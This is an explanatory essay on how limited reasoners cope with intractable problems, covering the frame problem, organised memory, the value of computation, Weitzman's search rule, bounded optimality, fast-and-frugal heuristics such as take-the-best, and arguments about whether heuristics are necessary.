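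In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow asks what, apart from breaking codes, a fast method for every problem in NP would let people do that they can't already do. Codes are an exception because their designers remove any structure that an attacker could use.

These successes show that people and computers can solve many cases of some intractable problems. The solvers still needed heuristics to choose their guesses, and the agents built on a strategy that mathematicians had already found promising, so the successes don't show that a reasoner could examine every argument or do without heuristics. But the need for heuristics is no reason to expect that hard questions will go unanswered.

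### Do ordinary beliefs have the right structure?

Cherniak estimates that an adult's general knowledge contains 100,000 entries, and solvers handle many formulas much larger than that. If someone could write those entries as clauses with a structure like a circuit's, a solver might quickly check them all for conflicts, even though their full truth table would be too large to write out. But nobody has written out a person's beliefs in this way, so there is no direct evidence of how hard the resulting formula would be to solve.

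Many everyday beliefs are plain facts, or rules with a single conclusion, such as "if the bath leaks and the joist slopes, the water reaches the wall". If all the householder's beliefs have these forms, or only deny that certain things are true together, unit propagation can test their consistency in polynomial time. The householder starts with the facts, adds whatever the rules force, and treats everything else as false. If this produces no conflict, the beliefs are consistent. The test no longer works in general once the beliefs include alternatives such as "the bath or the roof leaks", which are common when people are looking for a cause.

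People also work much more slowly than solvers. A modern solver can carry out a million propagation steps in a second. A person doing one step a second would need more than 11 days without a break to do as many.

Kardeş and DeDeo argue that the limits of SAT solvers should apply to people too, unless people have a power of insight that machines lack. One of their puzzles has only four letters and six clauses, but its solution is hard to see until the reader notices that two of the clauses together force one letter to be true. They tested their ideas about how people explain such solutions on the language model GPT-4o, and they state that the results are not evidence about human performance. The hotel example is another reason for some caution in comparing people with solvers, since a person who counts can avoid a search that defeats an ordinary solver.

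Even if a solver found no conflict among the householder's beliefs, the householder would still have to find new arguments and weigh uncertain ones. Calculating exact probabilities can be hard even when checking consistency is easy. Other people's arguments may be harder to check than the householder's own beliefs, because someone trying to mislead can choose a case in which the usual shortcuts fail.

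## How can a reasoner choose what to think about?

Even with a fast solver, the householder would have to decide which beliefs are relevant enough to test, and almost any belief can turn out to be relevant. Something as seemingly unrelated as a cousin's visit last week may explain why the stain grew when nobody in the household was using the bath. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that all reasoning about what to believe is *isotropic*, meaning that anything a person believes may bear on anything else. If so, a reasoner would seem to need to check every belief to find the relevant ones.

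### The frame problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem, a name they borrowed from artificial intelligence, where John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original problem in 1969. Suppose a robot paints an object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Its programmer has written one rule about how painting changes colour and another about how moving changes position. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer can add a rule that it doesn't, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require almost 100,000 such rules.

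A better solution is a general rule that things stay the same unless there is evidence that they changed. The rule has endless exceptions, such as when an object changes color because it was moved into a pot of paint. Classical logic can't express such a rule, because adding a premise never cancels an earlier conclusion. Researchers have developed other logics that can, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

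The philosophers' problem is how to decide which beliefs to reconsider. When a robot takes a cup with a spoon in it from a cupboard, it has to update its beliefs about where the cup and spoon are, but not about where the teapot is. A simple robot could check all its beliefs, but a robot that knew as much as a person could not do so every time it moved. Most programs of this kind update only the beliefs directly connected with the action, which is fast but may overlook the spoon. Fodor compared the difficulty to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking.

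Limiting the search to relevant beliefs doesn't remove the problem, because relevance depends on the task. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, because a program has to recognise its context from relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context. Fodor also rejected the reply that people use a heuristic to limit what they consider, because it doesn't explain how they set the limit.

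In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) describes the philosophical objections as only superficially related to the original problem. But whatever we call the difficulty, a reasoner still has to find relevant beliefs.

If any belief may be relevant, as Fodor argues, only a complete search could guarantee that a reasoner has overlooked nothing relevant. Dietrich and Fields contend that his theory of the mind is committed to ideal rationality, a standard that people don't meet. A limited reasoner needs only to find relevant beliefs much more often than chance, which doesn't require looking at them all. A search engine, for example, can use an index built in advance to find every page containing both "banana" and "mandolin" among billions in a fraction of a second. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't explain how anyone works out that bananas and mandolins are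 relevant.

In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers argues that Fodor made the problem look harder by comparing individual thought with science. Scientists work together over months or years and keep written records, while a person often has to think alone in seconds. Carruthers suggests that the mind consists largely of specialised systems, or modules, each using only a small part of what the person knows. Language combines their results, so one sentence can link a fact about visitors with a fact about water. Each module's work would then be manageable, but the person would still need to produce the useful sentence out of all the possible ones.

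### Organised memory

Cherniak (1983) gives a psychological answer in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*. He draws on the standard distinction between long-term memory, which holds most of a person's beliefs, and short-term memory, which holds about six items at once. In this model, people can draw a conclusion from two beliefs only when both are in short-term memory.

Recalling beliefs at random would almost never bring the right ones together. If six of 100,000 beliefs came to mind at random, the chance that they included a particular pair would be about one in 333 million. Cherniak argued that a creature with such a memory would act so erratically that we could not say it had beliefs. Since searching all of memory takes too long, he concluded that memory has to group beliefs by subject.

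Suppose 100,000 beliefs are divided into 1,000 groups of 100. Comparing every pair within one group takes 4,950 comparisons, compared with about 5 billion for the whole memory. But only about 0.1% of all pairs fall within the same group. With ten groups of 10,000, about 10% do, but searching one group takes about 50 million comparisons. A reasoner with smaller groups can search each one faster, but it misses more of the connections between beliefs in different groups.

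This arrangement leads to some obvious mistakes. In one of Cherniak's examples, a man holds a lighted match near a gasoline tank to see whether the tank is empty. He knows that flames ignite gasoline and that the match has a flame, but he is thinking of the match as a source of light. Cherniak explained a scientific failure in the same way. For at least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria, and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. They seem to have remembered the first fact as a laboratory nuisance and the second as microbiological theory, so they did not consider that a mould might release something that stops bacteria growing.

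Cherniak concluded that "global rationality requires some local irrationality". He acknowledged that his argument shows only that some grouping is necessary, not that people's actual grouping is the best possible. His argument also only partly answers Fodor, because the groups reflect connections that were useful to people or their ancestors in the past, so they help least when a problem requires a new connection. For example, a householder who remembers the cousin's visit only as family news may never think of it while looking at the ceiling.

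### Which beliefs and questions are clutter?

A reasoner can also save effort by not drawing some conclusions. Anyone who believes that a stain is brown could infer that it is brown or square, then that it is brown or square or wet, and so on without end. In 1986 the philosopher Gilbert Harman gave the rule that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". The rule applies only to explicit beliefs, since Harman (1984) thought that large numbers of implicit beliefs don't produce clutter by themselves.

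Jane Friedman developed this idea in 2018. She calls a question junk for someone if having an answer would serve none of their interests. Under her principle, people should not believe any answer to a question that is junk for them, however good the evidence. In her words, "evidence alone doesn't demand belief", so what people ought to believe would depend partly on what they care about.

*In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) rejects Friedman's principle. Suppose you have good evidence that it will rain today and that your neighbour takes an umbrella to work when it rains. You have no interest in whether the neighbour will take one today, but the question crosses your mind. The principle implies that you must not conclude that the neighbour will, even though you can see that this follows. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues find this implausible. A defender could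 reply that asking a question gives someone an interest in the answer, but then no question that anyone asks would be junk, and practical interests would no longer limit what people may believe.

They propose instead that people should not *ask or consider* junk questions. In one of Friedman's examples, someone has an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building and starts wondering about the people leaving a nearby station. Most of the wasted attention goes to watching these people, before the person forms a belief about them. So the mistake seems to be taking up the question, not answering it.

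This version seems better, because most of the effort of reasoning comes before the final step of believing. But a reasoner often can't tell that a question is junk without thinking about it a little, and the reasoner's interests may change. For example, the cousin's visit had nothing to do with plumbing until the stain appeared. So anyone following the rule needs a heuristic for quickly guessing which questions will matter.

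Harman also argued that people should not revise their beliefs by updating a probability for each one, because this would be too hard. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, warns against inferring that a method is rational because its rival is too hard, since the preferred method may be hard as well. Harman thought people should change their beliefs as little as possible, but finding the smallest set of beliefs to give up so that no two of the remaining beliefs conflict is the Vertex Cover problem, which is NP-hard.

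### The value of a computation

Immanuel Kant thought it absurd to demand proof that an inquiry will be useful before starting it, because nobody can know this until the inquiry is finished. Cherniak agreed that nobody can have a guarantee, but he pointed out that people can often judge whether an inquiry is likely to help. Decision theory makes such judgements more precise by assigning a value to thinking itself. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of the thinking. For a single piece of thinking, that is:

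value of thinking = expected value of the best choice afterwards − expected value of the best choice now − cost of thinking

Suppose the householder is choosing between two repairs. Repair A is certain to be worth 10. Repair B is worth 14 if the pipe is easy to reach and 4 if it isn't, and the two are equally likely. B is worth 9 on average, so the best choice now is A. Suppose the householder could find out whether the pipe is easy to reach by studying the plans of the house. Half the time the householder would learn that B is worth 14 and choose it, and the other half would keep to A and get 10. The average is 12, which is 2 more than choosing A now. If the time and effort of studying the plans are worth 1, the net gain is 1. If they are worth 3, the householder should choose A without studying the plans.

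Thinking has value in this sense only if it might change the choice. If B is worth either 9 or 5, and A is better in both cases, learning B's value makes no difference. Many relevant arguments are therefore not worth examining. Someone who values truth for its own sake can use the same formula, but has to count accuracy as a benefit.

An unreliable argument is worth less. If the plans are out of date and give the right answer only 80% of the time, a favourable answer raises the average value of B to 12. The householder would get 12 or 10, each half the time, so studying the plans is worth 1 before costs. If the plans are right only 60% of the time, a favourable answer raises B's average only to 10, which is no better than A, so studying them is worth nothing.

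These values also limit how long it is worth thinking. Perfect knowledge of B would add only 2, so if each step of thinking subtracts 0.05, the best policy takes no more than 40 steps on average. *Selecting Computations* (2014) proves a general version of this limit and shows that the best policy in such a model is certain to stop eventually.

### Weitzman's rule

The order of inquiries also matters. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman found the best order for a searcher who can examine options one at a time and keep the best. Suppose examining an option costs c and has a probability p of revealing something worth V, and otherwise reveals nothing of value. Weitzman's rule gives each option a score, z.

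If the searcher already has something worth z, examining the option brings a gain of V − z with probability p. The expected gain equals the cost when p(V − z) = c, so the option's score is z = V − c/p. The searcher examines options from highest score to lowest, and stops after finding something worth at least as much as the highest remaining score.

Suppose two lines of inquiry each cost $1 to pursue. The first has a 10% chance of a result worth $30, so its score is 30 − 1/0.1 = 20. The second has a 50% chance of a result worth $10, so its score is 10 − 1/0.5 = 8. The reasoner should start with the first line, even though its average value before costs is only $3, compared with $5 for the second.

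Starting with the long shot is better because a result worth 30 makes the other inquiry unnecessary. The searcher then needs the likelier inquiry only if the long shot fails, and the average net gain is 5.6. A searcher who starts with the likelier inquiry should go on to the long shot even after finding a result worth 10, and the average net gain is 5.5. If there were time for only one inquiry, the likelier one would be better, with an average net gain of 4 rather than 2.

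The rule is easy to apply because each score depends on only one option. Thirty inquiries can be ordered in about 2.7 × 10³² ways, but the searcher needs to calculate only 30 scores and sort them. Like Simon's house seller, the searcher stops once a set standard is met, but calculates that standard from costs and probabilities.

The calculation assumes that the searcher knows these costs and probabilities, and that the result of one inquiry doesn't change another's chance of success. If either assumption is false, the rule is a heuristic. The second is false when someone looks for the cause of a leak, because finding that the roof is dry makes the bath a more likely cause.

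### Who decides how much to think about thinking?

The householder needed several probabilities and some arithmetic to find out whether the plans were worth studying. Working these out took time and thought, as studying the plans would. To find out whether that was worth doing, the householder would have to think again, and so on without end.

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary maximising of expected utility from a standard he called type II rationality, which takes the costs of deliberation into account. This standard describes what a reasoner should achieve, but not how. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that choosing the best sequence of thoughts is often harder than the original decision. Good suggested a fairly simple procedure for chess, but they call it "far from optimal". In practice, a reasoner who accepts Good's standard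 still needs a heuristic to approach it.

Russell and Wefald ended the regress by estimating the value of each step of thinking as if it were the last, without asking whether the estimate was worth making. This can make a reasoner stop too early. Suppose the householder has two independent sets of plans, each right 60% of the time. Studying either set alone is worth nothing. But if both are favourable, which happens 26% of the time, B is worth about 10.9 on average, so studying both is worth 0.24. Even after subtracting 0.05 for studying each set, starting is worthwhile, but a householder who considers only one step ahead won't start. In the models that *Selecting Computations* covers, the one-step rule never favours more thinking when the best policy is to stop.

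In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald showed that their one-step assumption is "untenable in general", but it worked well in the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips moves which can't affect the result. Their program also examined significantly fewer positions, although both programs judged positions in the same way. The one-step estimate is a heuristic, and its success in Othello doesn't show how well it works elsewhere.

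In 1991, the economist Barton Lipman showed that, under certain conditions, the regress of decisions about how to decide converges. A theorist can then describe the person as making a single best choice, given how the person sees the options. The regress therefore doesn't prove that a theory in which thinking takes time and effort must be incoherent. But Lipman's result doesn't give the person a practical way to reach that choice.

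### Judging the program instead of the act

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by evaluating whole programs instead of individual thoughts. They call a program *bounded-optimal* if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. They judge the program by its overall performance, taking into account the time and computation it spends thinking, so it doesn't have to prove that it is the best or calculate the value of each thought.

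Suppose a machine has to make many choices between A and B. Some are like the choice between the two repairs, where thinking adds 2 to the result but uses up 1. In the others, B is worth 9 or 5, so thinking adds nothing but still uses up 1. A quick check, which uses up 0.3, shows which kind each choice is. The table gives the average result of three programs.

| Share of choices where thinking helps | Never think | Always think | Check first, then think if it helps |
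|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 80% | 10.0 | 10.6 | 10.5 |

Each of the three programs is best in one of these environments. Metareasoning, here meaning checking whether to think, is worthwhile only in the middle one. If thinking rarely helps, a machine does best overall by never thinking, even though thinking would have helped with some choices.

Russell and Subramanian compare this with a change in moral philosophy, from judging single acts to judging general policies. A familiar objection is that following a policy seems foolish when breaking it would be better. A defender of bounded optimality can reply that noticing the exception also takes thought. A machine that checks for exceptions is running a different program, and the computation this takes counts against that program.

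A designer still has to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian proved that certain programs were optimal for simple machines, including a model of an automated mail-sorting facility. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so designers of more complex systems usually need heuristics to find a good one. The designer also needs to know about the environment, because the best program in the table changes with the share of choices where thinking helps.

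Reasoners can do some of this designing themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (Doyle, 1988) describes a reasoner that chooses the "laws of thought" governing its automatic reasoning. For example, a householder might decide to check the roof first whenever a stain follows heavy rain, and from then on do so without deliberating. Cherniak suggested that in people the regress ends because natural selection has made them begin certain inquiries instinctively. This explains how people can start thinking without first deciding to, but instincts that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit modern questions.

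Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to human psychology, which they call *resource rationality*. A researcher specifies a task, the mental operations available to people, and how much time or effort each operation takes. The researcher then works out the best strategy under those limits and compares it with what people do. People don't have to work out the strategy themselves, because they may have acquired it through learning or evolution. If the strategy doesn't match people's behaviour, the researcher may revise the assumptions about time and effort, so the theory is testable only if there is independent evidence for those assumptions.

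The best strategy may also be too hard for the researcher to find. According to *Learning to Select Computations* (2018), a later version of the 2017 paper, choosing computations optimally is itself intractable. The 2018 version presents a program that learns to approximate the best choices, relying on the fact that the value of information lies between the one-step estimate and the value of perfect information. For the householder with two sets of plans, those limits are 0 and 2. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* also notes that earlier work used simplifications to avoid the full problem. Resource rationality therefore explains why a particular heuristic may be worth having, but finding that heuristic usually requires other heuristics.

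### How much should a language model reason?

Designers of AI agents face the same choice. In *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, Yin and Feng (2026) describe a request to replace one icon on a web page with another already in use there. A capable agent may spend several minutes rereading the project's files before it changes two lines. Yin and Feng also cite research in which extra reasoning by language models wasted effort and sometimes made the answers worse.

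Their method has the agent estimate what a task requires, try the smallest plan that might work, and look at more files only if a check fails. In a simulator, it completed all 121 editing tasks, as did the strongest competing method, but at 85% lower cost. Against a competitor that also adjusted how much it read, the saving was only 16%. The simulator assumed that the agent could make every edit, so these figures measure wasted reading, not any real agent's ability. In a smaller test with the language model GPT-4o, there was less waste, but still some.

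The initial estimate is a heuristic, and Yin and Feng deliberately make it optimistic. This is safe only because the agent learns from a failed check that it has read too little. A householder who blames the bath without considering the roof may get no such warning until the next heavy rain.

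## How well do heuristics work, and are they necessary?

In several tests of prediction, rules that ignored most of the information were more accurate than a standard statistical method that used all of it. Using a heuristic therefore doesn't always mean giving up accuracy to save effort, though people often think of it that way. These results don't show that a limited reasoner has to rely on heuristics. The usual argument for that conclusion starts from the premise that ideal reasoning is intractable, but the argument has a gap.

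### Take-the-best

Someone using take-the-best checks cues in order of *validity* and stops at the first one that distinguishes the two options. A cue's validity is the share of the pairs it distinguishes for which it gives the correct answer. If the city with rent control has more homelessness in 90 of the 100 pairs where only one city has rent control, the validity of rent control is 0.9. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, illustrate the rule with data on American cities. The table lists the cues from most to least valid, and a 1 predicts more homelessness.

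| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To compare Chicago with New Orleans, the user first checks rent control. Neither city has it, so the user checks vacant homes next. Chicago has few and New Orleans doesn't, so the user correctly picks Chicago without checking the other four cues. Los Angeles and New York differ only on the last cue, so comparing them takes all six. If no cue distinguished two cities, the user would guess.

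The rule gets five of the six pairs right and needs two cues per pair on average. It wrongly picks New York over Chicago because New York has rent control. *Tallying*, which means counting each city's 1s, gives the same six answers but uses all six cues every time.

### Fitting old data and predicting new data

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared four methods on 20 data sets covering subjects such as house prices, rainfall and school drop-out rates. The methods were take-the-best, tallying, multiple regression, which calculates the cue weights that best match the known data, and Minimalist, which works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order. They trained each method on a random half of the cities, schools or other objects in each data set and tested it on the other half.

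| Method | Cues used on average | Correct on the half it learned from | Correct on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fit the old data best but lost nine points on new data, while take-the-best lost only four. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall in *Homo Heuristicus* that when they asked audiences to guess the result in advance, experienced decision theorists consistently and wrongly expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

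Take-the-best's advantage over regression was small, though, and a Bayesian network that took days of computing time predicted slightly better on the same 20 problems, by an average of up to three points. The researchers also supplied the cues. A householder with a stained ceiling would have to think of the cues first, and take-the-best doesn't help with that.

### Bias and variance

A prediction method can go wrong in two ways. *Bias* is the error that remains after averaging the method's estimates over many samples of data. *Variance* measures how much the estimates change from one sample to another. The average squared error of an estimate is its bias squared plus its variance. Random noise in the outcome adds further error to a prediction.

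Suppose the true humidity is 62% in one room and 58% in another. A cheap meter is right on average, but its readings have a standard deviation of six points. Averaging each room's readings separately gives unbiased estimates. Averaging all the readings together gives about 60% for both rooms. This shared average has a bias of two points for each room, but it varies less because it uses twice as many readings. A compromise is to take the midpoint between a room's own average and the shared one.

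| Readings per room | Average squared error, separate averages | Shared average | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 22 | 23.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

With up to four readings per room, ignoring which room each reading came from gives better estimates than estimating each room separately. With five or more, it gives worse estimates, because more readings reduce the variance but not the bias from ignoring the room.

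Regression can *overfit* small samples. It estimates a weight for every cue while allowing for the relations between cues, and some of those relations are accidents of the sample. Take-the-best ignores the relations and orders cues by validity. A cue that is highly valid in one half of the data is usually highly valid in the other. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a test on 83 German cities with nine cues, which can be put in 362,880 orders. The order that worked best on one half of the cities predicted the other half less accurately than the order by validity.

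In some environments take-the-best loses nothing by ignoring the later cues. If the best weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, no combination of later cues can outweigh an earlier one, so weighing all the cues gives the same answers as take-the-best. Four of the 20 data sets had weights of this kind. If the weights are equal, three cues against a city should outweigh one in its favour, and take-the-best gets such cases wrong. Tallying does better when there are many useful cues.

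Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that ignoring information can help even when thinking takes no time or effort. I. J. Good had argued in 1967 that leaving available observations unused is irrational. The midpoint column suggests a way to reconcile these views, since with four or five readings the householder does best by relying only partly on the room labels. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that take-the-best and tallying are extreme cases of Bayesian inference, with infinitely strong prior assumptions. In their simulations, methods between these heuristics and ordinary regression predicted best.

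So the information does no harm if the reasoner gives it the right weight. But in the humidity example, the right weight depends on the true difference between the rooms, which the householder doesn't know, and therefore a simple rule may still be the best available.

### When heuristics lead people astray

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was 31, outspoken and bright, and had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller. This must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the students made this mistake because people judge probability by how well a description fits a type, and Linda sounds like a feminist.

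Critics reply that the students may have taken "probable" to mean "plausible", or "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Wording seems to explain part of the result, though many people still made the error when the wording changed. When Tversky and Kahneman asked another group which statement they would bet on to win $10, the error rate fell to 56%. In a similar problem about heart attacks, 65% made the error when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description.

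Both schools agree that people use heuristics and that heuristics sometimes fail, but they disagree about what counts as failure. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether judgements were consistent with logic and probability theory, while Gigerenzer's school asks whether they help people succeed in the world. Someone can break a rule of probability in the Linda problem without suffering for it. Gigerenzer adds that research on biases treated an economic theory as a universal standard for individuals, which the theory's founders had not intended, and that governments then used the findings to justify paternalism.

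Researchers also disagree about the choice of tasks. Gigerenzer and Brighton complain that the other school designed virtually every experiment to reveal an error. But Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, point out that researchers who show heuristics succeeding also choose both the task and the environment. Neither set of experiments was a random sample of everyday judgements, so we can't learn from either how often people's heuristics work.

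Some evidence suggests that people can adjust their heuristics to the task. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto had participants judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. For one group, take-the-best determined the right answer in about 90% of cases, and for the second group a weighted sum of all the cues did. With feedback, choices that agreed with take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second.

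### Deciding from very few samples

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) defends quick judgements differently. In many experiments, people's answers match a Bayesian calculation on average but vary widely from person to person. For example, researchers asked people to predict a cake's total baking time, given that it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best prediction, but individual answers varied much like the baking times of real cakes. Each person seemed to have considered only one or a few possibilities, drawn at random in proportion to their probability.

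Statisticians often use hundreds or thousands of such samples. Michael Mozer and colleagues therefore argued that people who use only two are not doing Bayesian reasoning at all. Vul and colleagues reply that a few samples may be best once the time it takes to draw them is taken into account.

Suppose someone faces a long series of choices between two options, one of which has a 70% chance of being right each time. Always choosing the more likely option would make them right 70% of the time, while choosing by a single sample would make them right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). In the table, each choice takes 20 seconds to carry out, each sample takes another 2 seconds, and the person follows the majority of the samples.

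| Samples per choice | Share right | Choices per hour | Right choices per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 180 | 90 |
| 1 | 58% | 164 | 95 |
| 3 | 61% | 138 | 85 |
| 100 | 70% | 16 | 11 |

One sample gives the most right choices per hour. If a sample took only a fifth of a second, three would be better than one.

The argument works only if the person can use the time saved for further choices of similar value. A householder choosing one expensive repair has less reason to hurry. Small samples also tend to miss rare disasters, since a 1% risk has a 97% chance of not appearing in three samples. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* offers a partial answer, proposing that people give extreme events extra attention because their time is limited. This could explain why dramatic risks come to mind so easily.

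There is also some doubt about whether people are sampling. Their answers might instead vary because each person remembers only a few cakes. But Vul and colleagues cite studies in which one person's repeated guesses had independent errors, as random samples would.

Taking fewer samples saves time, but it doesn't make an intractable Bayesian model tractable, because drawing even one sample can take too long. Vul and colleagues assume that people can draw samples from the correct probabilities given the evidence. A method that could always do this quickly could also estimate those probabilities quickly, but Dagum and Luby showed that estimating them is intractable.

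### Can a heuristic explain how people reach an ideal?

When psychologists find that their model of some mental ability is intractable, they often say that people must use heuristics to compute it. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that this explains nothing. They hold that a function can describe a human ability only if people could compute it with realistic time and memory, a claim Van Rooij calls the *tractable cognition thesis*.

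Suppose a theory states that people accept the most coherent set of beliefs, as Thagard proposed, and that they find it with a fast heuristic. If P ≠ NP, the heuristic must sometimes produce a different set. The theory then makes conflicting predictions about which set people accept, so at least one of its two claims is false in those cases.

Unless P equals NP, the heuristic must fail on infinitely many inputs. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers to those inputs in a table and have a fast, exact method, which would mean that P equals NP. This is less damaging than it sounds, because infinitely many inputs can still be a tiny share of the total, and a person meets only finitely many in a lifetime.

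Another reply is that the heuristic always comes close to the most coherent set. Suppose the two never differed on more than three of 100 propositions. A computer could run the heuristic, try all 166,751 ways of changing up to three of its answers, and keep the most coherent result. That would also be a fast, exact method. The argument doesn't rule out the 87.8% guarantee for coherence, because a set of beliefs can score almost as well as the best one and still differ from it on many propositions.

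Having several heuristics doesn't help either, even if for every input at least one of them gives the right answer. If a person could quickly recognise the right answer, running all the heuristics and picking that answer would again solve the problem exactly. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and Wright examined five interpretations of the claim that people behave only "as if" they were computing the ideal, and found that none avoids the difficulty.

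Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that psychologists have to change their theory of what people compute. Cherniak did this when he replaced ideal rationality with *minimal rationality*, which requires people to make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences available to them.

Lowering the standard does not always make a problem tractable, however. Suppose a randomised program for judging whether a formula is satisfiable was right 51% of the time on every formula. The majority answer from about 13,500 runs would be right 99% of the time, so a fast program of this kind would make SAT easy. Finding a "good enough" answer, defined as one that makes a set number of clauses true, is also as hard as SAT if that number can be as high as the total. By contrast, perfect answers to 2-SAT are easy to compute. A theory revised to lower the standard therefore still needs a proof that it is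 tractable.

This criticism applies to explanations, not to the heuristics themselves. SAT solvers are useful even though they are slow on some formulas. A psychologist can make a similar claim about people, but then has to specify which cases people handle well, as with the Bayesian models.

### Where do good heuristics come from?

Gigerenzer's school holds that people have an *adaptive toolbox*, a collection of simple heuristics suited to their surroundings. Each is quick to apply, which supporters have often cited as an advantage over ideal rationality. But Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018), in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, argued that the theory leaves out the intractable work of finding the right heuristics, which falls to evolution, development or learning.

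Rich and colleagues model an environment as a list of situations, in each of which certain events occur and certain actions are satisfactory. A heuristic is a series of rules of the form "if this event occurs, take that action", ending with a default action. Another series of rules determines which heuristic to use. Together, the heuristics and these rules form a toolbox, and its score is the share of situations in which it selects a satisfactory action. With ten actions, there are about 4 × 10⁴⁵ possible toolboxes for ten events and 3 × 10¹⁹⁸ for 100 events.

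Finding a toolbox of limited size that reaches a set score is NP-hard. To see why, suppose a plumber has the related task of choosing five warning signs such that every kind of leak produces at least one of them. Checking a proposed five is easy, but 100 possible signs give about 75 million sets of five, and a sign that catches many leaks may add little if the other four already catch them.

Finding a good toolbox of heuristics remains hard even when a good one is certain to exist, so an environment that suits heuristics doesn't necessarily make them easy to find. The problem also remains hard when the environment changes one small item at a time. If each adjustment were easy, one could solve the original problem by starting with an almost empty environment and adjusting the toolbox as each item was added.

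Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, extend the result to minds made entirely of specialised modules and to resource-rational minds. In this model, a mind that maximises expected utility by exhaustive search is easy to evolve because a short, fixed program is enough, but the individual would have to do an impossible amount of computing.

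Defenders of the toolbox could reply that evolution produced good heuristics by luck. Rich and colleagues compare this with explaining 100 tails in a row by saying that a fair coin happened to land that way. An explanation should identify a process that tends to produce good heuristics. People would also have needed to be lucky again each time their environment changed.

A better reply is that these theorems concern the worst case, and real environments may be easier. Rich and colleagues accept this and suggest that the world may be "friendly" to both thinking and evolution. They want researchers to identify which features of an environment make good heuristics easy to find.

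The result also allows modest success. If there are two actions and exactly one is satisfactory in each situation, always taking the one that is satisfactory more often succeeds at least half the time, and finding that action requires only counting. Simsek and Buckmann (2015) found in *Learning From Small Samples* that a few examples are enough for substantial progress in learning simple heuristics. Rieskamp and Otto's participants also learned from feedback which kind of strategy suited their task. Such learners choose among a few kinds of rule for one task, which is much easier than assembling a toolbox for any possible environment.

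### Must a limited reasoner use heuristics?

Not everyone who faces an intractable problem needs a heuristic. Some cases are small enough to search completely, such as a truth table for ten propositions, and others, such as 2-SAT, have a fast, exact method. People may also solve an easier problem than the one the theorist posed, and solve it exactly. Their method is then a heuristic only when judged as a solution to the theorist's harder problem.

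If P ≠ NP, a reasoner with limited time who takes on whatever questions arise will get some wrong, leave some unanswered, or run out of time. Some failures are unavoidable even if P = NP, because first-order logic is undecidable.

A reasoner can't accept all the easy questions and reject the rest, because no general test identifies every easy question in advance. It also has to decide which arguments to look for before it has examined them all. It must make some of these choices without a guarantee, so it needs heuristics, meaning methods that save effort but may miss the best answer.

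This claim doesn't establish that people's heuristics are good or that evolution supplied them. It also gives no reason to prefer one heuristic to another. To choose between heuristics, we need tests like Czerlinski's, in which a rule has to handle cases it did not learn from.

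## Could an ideal reasoner with unlimited time verify every claim?

No. A reasoner that computed for ever would eventually confirm every claim that has a proof, but it couldn't always recognise a claim that has none. Without some evidence about the pipe above the householder's ceiling, neither this reasoner nor a logically omniscient one could tell whether the pipe had cracked.

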